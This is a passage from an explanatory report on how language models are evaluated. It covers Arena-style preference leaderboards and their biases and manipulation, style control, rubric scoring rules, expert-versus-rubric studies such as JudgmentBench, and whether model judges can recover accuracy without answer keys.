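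Small gaps near the top of a leaderboard are therefore often meaningless. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing its best and worst possible ranks. The best is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In the ten-model sample table in *Arena-Rank*, Grok 4 is third at 1093, with an interval of 1078 to 1108. Only the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has an interval entirely above Grok 4's, but seven models, including Gemini, have intervals that reach above 1078, so Grok 4's spread runs from second to eighth.

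A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If the voters share a bias, more votes will give a more precise estimate of the biased rating.

A rating also depends on which prompts people submit. On Scale AI's leaderboard, coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%, while most of the rest were everyday questions and chat. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rating of 1094 without extended thinking and 1067 with it. Versions with longer thinking won more often on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to raise those versions' overall ratings.

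### Who does the judging

Volunteers are cheap and numerous. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. It's harder to know what they can judge. Scale AI checks its users' identities and knows that 89% have a degree and that their median age is 31, but a degree in history doesn't help much with a question about tax. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they can easily vote for a response that is confident but wrong.

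Paid experts can catch such mistakes in their own field, which is why OpenAI hired professionals to compare work for GDPval, its test of professional tasks. But expert comparisons can be slow. If a bereavement specialist needs 15 minutes to compare two letters properly, 1,000 comparisons take 250 hours, and that only reduces the margin of error for one pair of models to 22 points.

Model judges are much faster and cheaper than experts, but it is less certain how well they substitute for people. Arena trained a model on millions of its own votes and found that the model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The general-purpose models had trouble choosing between two strong responses when neither was better in every respect. Arena's model is the better substitute for its voters, but it presumably also learned their weaknesses as judges.

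All of these judges can miss factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025), which compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges, found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate judgment on each quality, with its own Elo rating, made the model judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy. It didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments, perhaps because people who can't spot an error still miss it when asked about accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) likewise found that model judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

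Some judges favor a response because of its position. With a model judge, the evaluator can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same response wins both times. A voting site can't ask its visitors to judge every pair twice, but if it assigns the sides at random, each model gets the favored side about half the time. The bias then makes the gaps between models look smaller without favoring any one model.

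Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases from May 2026, in votes collected after Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Randomly assigning models to sides does not address the second bias. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression.

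**Length.** On Scale AI's leaderboard, a response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Some of those long responses surely deserved to win, so the figures alone don't measure a bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) provides better evidence. It modified a benchmark with a model judge, using a regression fitted to the judge's choices to predict what the judge would have chosen if both responses had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also like long responses, and Arena did not correct for length at that time, so the model judge must have favored length even more than people did.

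**Self-preference.** In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This is a problem if the judge is also a competitor, but it is difficult to measure. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model may prefer its own responses because they are better, and that earlier studies couldn't distinguish this from bias because they relied mostly on subjective tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) makes the same objection to measures that compare the scores a judge gives to itself and to others, and proposes using "gold" judgments as a stand-in for the true quality of each response. Arena's comparison with human voters partly meets the objection, since people should also notice if a response is better.

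Another explanation for apparent self-preference is that a judge that got a hard question wrong is likely to accept the same wrong answer from any model. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) therefore compare how often a judge wrongly votes for itself with how often it wrongly votes for another model's incorrect response. They estimate that accounting for this could cut the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%, so the bias may well be smaller than early studies implied. An evaluator who can choose a judge that isn't one of the models being compared should still do so, because it has no downside.

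### Controlling for style

If length wins votes, the regression can give it a rating of its own. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this method, style control, on Arena in August 2024. As they explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, each comparison gets extra terms for the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes:

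P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + g·z) / 400))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The computer estimates g, the value of length in rating points, together with the models' ratings. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 20 extra tokens matter a lot if the responses have 20 and 40 tokens, and hardly at all if they have 500 and 520.

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a gap of 100 points, but A's letters have 600 words and B's have 200, so z is 0.5. If g is 120, length accounts for 120 × 0.5 = 60 of the 100 points. With the remaining 40 points, A would win about 56% of the time if the letters were equally long. The regression can separate the two effects because each model's responses vary in length from one prompt to the next.

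Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Scale AI saw similar changes a year later, when its adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. o3, which often left out the formatting that users liked, climbed from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

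Scale AI also controlled for loading time and found that users preferred slower responses. It suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says the correlation could have another cause.

Arena later added controls for emoji and tone, using another language model to classify tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative responses did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as style lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. A bank could reasonably want that adjustment when choosing a model for calculations, but not for letters, where tone matters a lot.

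Style control has two weaknesses that better estimation won't fix. First, length and quality often go together. A response that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and usually better, and the regression may attribute the improvement to length instead of to the model. Li and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials in which researchers would vary the length themselves. Second, the method adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. It has no term for whether a statement is true, so a false claim that impresses voters still raises the model's rating. Arena now publishes a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

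In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

### How leaderboards can go wrong

The developers who compete on a leaderboard also have reasons to influence it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed investigation of this. The researchers assembled data on 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of those models got fewer comparisons than its rivals.

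"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Arena for letting developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the version they chose. It reports 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts rely on asking the models who made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because the top-scoring version was usually lucky as well as good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

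Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the highest score exploits that noise.

The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated models arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would produce a gain closer to Arena's figure. If twenty identical models each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, as in the Cohere experiment, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.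 New votes after release would then gradually remove the excess, as Arena says.

New votes won't remove the advantage of picking the version that Arena's visitors like best. Arena regards such selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it is one depends on how closely the visitors' taste matches what other users need. With Llama 4, for example, Meta's high-scoring entry was a version customised for human preference, not the model it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard.

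The researchers also argued that Arena's data helps developers train models specifically to score well on Arena. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training mix, and 49.9% at 70%. MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% at 30% and 65.9% at 70%, so the models had apparently learned to give answers the judge prefers without learning more facts. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and a model judge, and so can't show what would happen with live voters. The objection is fair, though the researchers noted that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

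The paper and Arena also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. The paper puts the share for fully open-source models at 8.9%. Arena put the share for open models at 40.9%, because it included models such as Llama, whose developers publish the weights but not everything else. The paper counts those separately, at 29.7%, and the two categories add up to 38.6%.

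Removing models is a more serious problem for the ratings themselves. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its rating from old prompts even as the mix of prompts changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that was good at Russian could have gained from this, but only if it was still collecting votes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four.

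Careless or dishonest voters are a separate problem. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are poor, models can move by up to five places. They considered both apathetic voters, who don't try to choose well, and adversarial ones, who want a particular model to win. If one vote in ten is a coin toss, a true win rate of 76% becomes 73.4%, which under the rating formula shrinks a gap of 200 points to 176. If one vote in ten always goes to the same model, its win rate rises from 50% to 55%, which is worth 35 points, enough to lift the seventh model in the *Arena-Rank* sample table to second.

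An adversarial voter first has to identify the favored model's anonymous response, most easily by asking the models which they are. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also tightened its limit on repeated votes from very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September it added a filter for people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, which should catch careless voters more easily than an attacker who votes honestly most of the time.

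Arena has acted on some of the criticisms in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It has published its ranking code and now gives more weight to comparisons involving models that appear less often, though this widens confidence intervals. Arena also promises a public list of retired models in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If a model collected votes anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes.

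Developers may still test several versions in private and withdraw them, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Readers can see that a new score is preliminary, but they can't see how many versions the developer tried first.

### Better is not the same as good

Even with honest voters and no private testing, the bank could not learn from a rating whether any of the letters are fit to send. For example, three models might write only kind, accurate letters, while every letter from another three names the wrong documents, though some are better written than others. If voters compare models only within each group and the two tables of wins match, both groups get the same ratings, because the likelihood depends only on which model beat which.

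The voters may have known the difference between the two groups. On Scale AI's leaderboard, they could have chosen "both good" for the first and "both bad" for the second, but the regression treats both options as 0.5. The bank could count "both bad" votes separately, but it would have to allow for drift in voters' standards. It could also include a letter written by its own staff in the comparisons to measure how often people prefer a model's letter to the human one. It would still need another way to decide whether the human letter was good enough.

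## Scoring with rubrics, and how they compare with preferences

A rubric can tell the bank whether a letter is fit to send, provided that someone who knows the work can say in advance what a fit letter contains. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, without looking at any other letter. The bank's bereavement team might write these ten criteria, with more points for the more important ones:

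1. The letter offers condolences before it mentions any forms (2 points).
2. It spells both names correctly (1).
3. It correctly explains what happens to the joint account (4).
4. It names the right documents to send (4).
5. It says where to send them (1).
6. It says how long the process takes (1).
7. It says whether she can use the account in the meantime (3).
8. It gives a direct phone number (2).
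9. It avoids banking jargon (1).
10. It has no more than 300 words (1).

A program can check the last criterion by counting words. A reader has to judge most of the others, but each is a narrower question than "Is this a good letter?"

### How the marks become a score

Suppose letter A names the wrong documents and letter B is 340 words long, but each meets the other nine criteria. The bank considers criteria 3, 4 and 7 critical.

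| Scoring rule | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted points | 80% | 95% |
| Pass only if the letter meets every critical criterion | 0 | 1 |
| Pass only if the letter meets every criterion (all-pass) | 0 | 0 |

If s is 1 for a criterion that the letter meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, then:

- share of criteria = Σs ÷ number of criteria
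- weighted score = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw
- all-pass score = 1 if every s is 1, and otherwise 0

All four rules are in use, and some benchmarks report more than one. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, reports both a weighted score and an all-pass score. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, ranks models by the third rule, so an attempt passes if it meets every criterion labeled "crux" or "critical". Weights can also be negative, which deducts points for particular mistakes. In *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of long professional projects, weights range from 1 to 10 or from −1 to −10. If the bank deducted five points for an invented fee, including one would lower letter A's score from 80% to 55%.

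The choice of rule can change which model wins. Suppose every letter from one model meets nine of the ten criteria, while half of another model's letters meet all ten and the other half meet seven. The first model wins 90% to 85% on the share of criteria met, but loses 0% to 50% under all-pass.

The case for all-pass is strongest where one omission can ruin the work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. It has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, an agent must review the contracts of a company being sold for $458 million and report any clauses that the change of ownership would trigger. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that the task's writers planted in the files. Grupen et al. argue that a report that identifies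 eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the missing ones could change the price or surface after the sale.

Under this rule, even very good agents fail most tasks. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for 120 private tasks from Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in November but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 independent criteria would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time. The actual rate is higher, probably because an agent's failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. The rule also changes the order of the models. Muse Ember came fifth on criteria met but tied for second on tasks completed, the equivalent of two tasks ahead of Wonder Full, which had met slightly more criteria.

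All-pass scoring also magnifies mistakes in the rubric, because one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible. Harvey has removed 17 impossible criteria from the private tasks. If each was in a different task, no agent could have scored above 86% before the removal.

Another weakness of partial credit is that a response can earn it by doing nothing. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gives agents 70 questions about professional spreadsheets and grades the answers against 791 criteria. Many criteria forbid an error, such as giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars, or apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, so a blank answer would meet 263 of the 791 (33%). The paper therefore ranks models by all-pass, and Gemini 4 Argon leads by passing every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. To guard against answers that list everything, 39 of the questions have one criterion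 that requires every correct item and another that forbids any extra.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chat assistants, scores responses against weighted criteria written by physicians. Because the criteria contain the physicians' expertise, a model can grade each new assistant without a doctor reading every response. The model answers yes or no to each criterion without seeing its weight, and some criteria subtract points. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 test cases, nearly ten per case. Some concern medical accuracy and others tone. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) also lists appropriate escalation, which means directing a patient to more urgent care when necessary.

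Breaking quality into yes-or-no questions doesn't stop a judge from favoring its own work. GPT-5 scored its own HealthBench responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did, after adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency. The bias was greater on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. But in a separate test with criteria that a program could verify, Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker with rubrics than in pairwise comparison.

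### A direct comparison: JudgmentBench

The same experts rarely judge the same responses by both rubric and preference. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods this way on 30 legal tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task that gave points for substance, structure and style, and deducted points for invented or irrelevant material.

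The researchers needed to know which responses were better without relying on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task.

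Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the responses. For each task, a lawyer received one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

| Result | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
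| Share of comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation measures how well each method recovered the order of the three levels on a task, after combining all the lawyers' judgments. It is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average zero, so the rubrics did only a little better than chance.

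The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment. Each pair of levels got about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of favoring the higher level, a majority of 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. Pooling the comparisons therefore turned a modest advantage into a nearly perfect order. A bank that asks one employee to compare two letters should expect the employee to favor the higher-level one only about 67% of the time, despite the 0.908 correlation.

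More rubric scores wouldn't necessarily have helped. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the response from the higher level scored better only slightly more often than it scored worse. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

All eight model judges also did better with comparisons. For the rubric, the figures below show how often the higher level got the higher score, with ties counting as half:

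| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Four of these five models gave the higher rubric score to the supposedly worse response more often than not. For GPT-5.4, deductions explain much of this. On average, it awarded excellent-level responses more points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9). Without deductions, it scored the excellent response higher on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. A response that covers more material also has more chances to include something the rubric penalizes.

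### Did the test favor comparison?

The "excellent" responses were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. A judge who always chose the longer response would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% match rate may therefore reflect a preference for longer responses as much as legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues tested this by rewriting the weaker response in each pair to make it the longer one. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 new comparisons. The excellent response had won 70.3% of the same pairs before, but now it won only 43.7%. The researchers split its original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

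before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the advantage was associated with length. If the two responses had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. That is a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The split is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share unrelated to length.

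The lawyers may have been right to prefer the longer responses. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten responses may have improved as they got longer. But the lawyers only compared responses in this follow-up, so nobody knows how the same responses would have scored on the rubrics.

The way the researchers constructed the levels probably helped comparison too. All six qualities rose and fell together, so a general impression was enough to find the better response. A real memo might be deep but imprecise, so a reader has to weigh one quality against another. Yang and colleagues did test such mixed responses with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On 1,500 pairs, comparisons favored the intended response 58% of the time and rubrics 45%, a gap similar to the original one. However, no lawyers judged the mixed responses.

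It is also unclear how much the responses differed in substance. An attorney with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare neighboring levels, and it preferred the higher one in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. This second check was a pairwise comparison, so it could only confirm that the levels differed in ways that show up in a comparison. All the responses to a task came from one model working from the same documents, so they may have contained many of the same facts. If two letters both name the right documents, they should tie on a criterion about documents. The many ties could mean that the rubrics missed real differences, or that the responses differed little in what the rubrics were written to measure.

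One explanation for the result, that experts recognize qualities they can't easily write down, fits poorly with how the lawyers' choices varied by experience. Those with at least 20 years' experience favored the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If comparison drew on unwritten expertise, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from it.

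JudgmentBench is good evidence that comparison is faster and picks up overall differences between responses from the same model, but much weaker evidence that comparison measures legal quality more accurately.

Even if comparison ranks letters better, the bank would lose a lot by giving up its rubric. A rubric gives an absolute score with reasons. If a model names the wrong documents in a third of its letters, the bank can correct the instructions or have staff check that paragraph. Anyone who disputes a score can look up the criterion and the mark, and the bank can remove a faulty criterion and recalculate. A vote offers none of this, but voters can penalize a letter that sounds cold even though it meets all ten criteria. Some benchmarks, such as AA-Briefcase from Artificial Analysis, use both methods.

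A rubric can also guide a comparison, though the benefit may be small. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural models' responses sound in 47 languages, gave model judges a detailed rubric. The rubric improved their grading of single responses by 4.3 points on a standard accuracy measure, but their pairwise judgments by only about one point. In a comparison, the judge can already measure one response against the other.

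### Can models mark the criteria reliably?

A rubric with thousands of criteria is practical only if a model can apply it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to test whether models can. It has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion, one model's output and a human verdict on whether the output meets the criterion. The outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people independently labeled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the disagreements.

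Each of the 18 judge models received a balanced accuracy score, which averages how often the judge accepts a criterion that the output meets and how often it rejects one that the output doesn't meet. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on coding, at 89.4%. Measured against the final verdicts, the human labelers averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best models were about as reliable as the labelers.

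These figures apply to criteria with clear answers, because Peng and colleagues removed those that called for subjective preferences, relied on missing information or combined several conditions. A model might do well on "names the right documents" and much worse on "avoids banking jargon", and RuVerBench would not show the difference.

A judge's small error rate also matters more under all-pass scoring than when the score is the share of criteria met. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a letter meets, a perfect letter will average 95% when scored by share. Under all-pass scoring, if the errors are independent, it will pass about 60% of the time with ten criteria and about 5% of the time with 60. A low all-pass score can therefore reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

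Judges mainly erred by accepting outputs that met only part of a criterion, or by adding requirements it didn't contain. Three of the leading models made mostly different errors, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. This suggests that a panel of different models could correct some of the errors. Asking the same model three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped, but further votes added little.

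Scoring several criteria in one request saves money. On research reports, this had small and mixed effects on accuracy, but on the coding records every model tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. In the coding records, the judge has to find evidence for each criterion among a long series of edits, failures and repairs.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They compared five ways for a model to grade responses that experts had already scored. The simplest gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. In the other four, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, software searched for a better prompt, a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or the judge marked one required item at a time. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error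 as a percentage of the scoring scale. The researchers tried each of the last two methods on only two of the four benchmarks.

| Method | School essays | Responses to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one score | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Prompt tuned by software | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
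| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |

The simplest method was best or nearly best every time. Dev and colleagues also report that it cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline graders, but the baseline graders used the whole rubric too, so the improvement came from stronger models rather than the method's simplicity. A fair comparison of methods uses the same judge for each, as in the table.

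Weaker judges sometimes did better when they scored one rubric item at a time. On the biology answers, whose rubrics had up to 22 items, this cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. There were only 48 answers, and the method didn't help either model on the DNA-ordering tasks. All five judges are old by now.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Dev and colleagues mostly tested whether a judge could reproduce an expert's overall score, and they used subcriteria generated by a model, which may have split the rubric badly. Peng and colleagues tested whether a judge could answer specific questions that people had written. For a one-page letter, the bank could reasonably give a strong model all ten criteria at once and ask for a separate mark on each. For a long record of an agent's work, it would be safer to pay for one request per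 criterion.

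## Whether preference rankings recover correctness

The bank might need only one kind of score if either kind predicted the other. If the models that win comparisons also get calculations right, the bank could collect comparisons for everything and never write an answer key. It could instead rely on answer keys alone if accuracy predicts which models people prefer. Researchers have tested both ideas, the first more carefully than the second.

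### Ranking by accuracy without an answer key

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks that have answer keys and hid the keys from the judge. Three of them, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, were mentioned earlier. The other two are SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixture of reasoning tasks. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer, and left out questions that make no sense without options.

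Between 10 and 27 models answered the questions in each benchmark. A judge model, which did not have the answer key, then compared two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The researchers turned these choices into Bradley–Terry ratings, using about 5,000 comparisons for GPQA Diamond and 115,000 for BBH. As a baseline, the same judge marked each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted, also without the key.

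The table shows the percentage of model pairs that each ranking put in the wrong order, compared with the true accuracy ranking, when the judge was gpt-oss-20b. A perfect ranking would score 0%, and a random one would average 50%.

| Benchmark | Models | Pairwise comparison | Direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
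| BBH | 13 | 7.7% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% | 38.2% |

Comparison nearly reproduced the accuracy ranking on four benchmarks, but direct marking came slightly closer on all four. The argument for comparison therefore depends on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b itself answers only 4.9% of the questions correctly. It could not identify the correct answers, but its comparisons still ordered four fifths of the pairs correctly.

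*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why a weak judge harms direct marking more. A judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, and it also tends to reject right answers that it would not have given. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones.

Results with other weak judges varied widely. Remeli and Hardt report their results as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On SimpleQA, comparisons by the larger gpt-oss-120b reached 0.71, but those by Microsoft's phi-4 reached only 0.16 and those by Google's gemma-3-27b-it only 0.24. Comparison still beat direct marking for three of the four weak judges, including phi-4, whose direct marking scored −0.48. phi-4 had marked most "I don't know" responses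 as incorrect, although the benchmark's accuracy score ignored them, so it penalized models that declined instead of answering incorrectly. gemma-3-27b-it did better with direct marking (0.67), but it accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, and its few rejections happened to fall mostly on the least accurate models, so the higher score did not come from an ability to identify correct answers.

With a strong judge, marking answers directly worked better than comparing them. OpenAI's o3, which scores 59.3% on SimpleQA, reached 0.96 by marking and 0.82 by comparing.

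The paper's abstract overstates these results. It reports a Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree, above 0.9. That is true of four benchmarks but not of SimpleQA, where 11 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. With that many errors, the correlation can't exceed about 0.87. Remeli and Hardt's slides likewise give a τ above 0.79 for all the benchmarks, but 0.79 is roughly the average, and SimpleQA's τ was 0.56.

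### What the judge uses when both answers are right

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not settle the choice. These comparisons were still informative. When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from them alone, the average τ fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, so about 16% of pairs were in the wrong order.

One reason was a fault they call echo. Some models don't stop after the final answer. They repeat the last sentence over and over, or write a new question and answer that too. On BBH, a detector flagged 65% of answers for echo. It flagged none of GPT-4o's answers and 97.8% of those from the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Models that echoed tended to be less accurate, so a judge who disliked the repetition would usually favor the more accurate model, even when both answers were right.

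To test whether echo itself affected the judge's choices, the researchers took 500 BBH pairs in which neither answer had echo and added it to one answer by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3 in this experiment, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. It chose A 29% of the time when A had the repeated text and 81% when B had it. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the estimated effect was only 7 percentage points, though with so few pairs it could have been as large as 21.

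So the judge had a cue, echo, that happened to track accuracy in this group of models. The researchers' initial list included raw models and very small ones, which tend to run on. Echo would not help the judge compare polished commercial models that all stop where they should. A developer could also remove echo from a weak model without improving its accuracy. Remeli and Hardt corrected the ratings for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family, which barely changed the rankings. But they didn't test any models that a developer had optimized to win comparisons.

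The choice of models also helped, because the researchers dropped models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, which removed 22% on average. When they put the close models back on GSM8K, increasing the number from 27 to 41, τ fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, but both groups covered a wide range of ability. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about search systems, notes that a high correlation is easier to get with a large and varied group, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart. Gao (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that automatic rankings became much worse when the models performed similarly. The bank will probably face this harder case, choosing among three or four strong models.

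Even a perfect ranking would have two further limits. Like any rating from comparisons, it would still put the best of several very inaccurate models first. The judge was also asked which answer was correct, whereas Arena asks its visitors which response they prefer. The study is therefore good evidence that comparison can recover accuracy when the judge is looking for it, but weaker evidence about ordinary votes.

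### When the wrong answer wins

Votes on answers with citations give some idea of what ordinary voters look for. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on responses from models that can search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Votes rose with the number of supporting citations (coefficient 0.29, where zero would mean no association) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

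These are correlations, and responses with many citations may be better in other ways. Still, a voter who checked the sources should have counted an irrelevant citation against the response.

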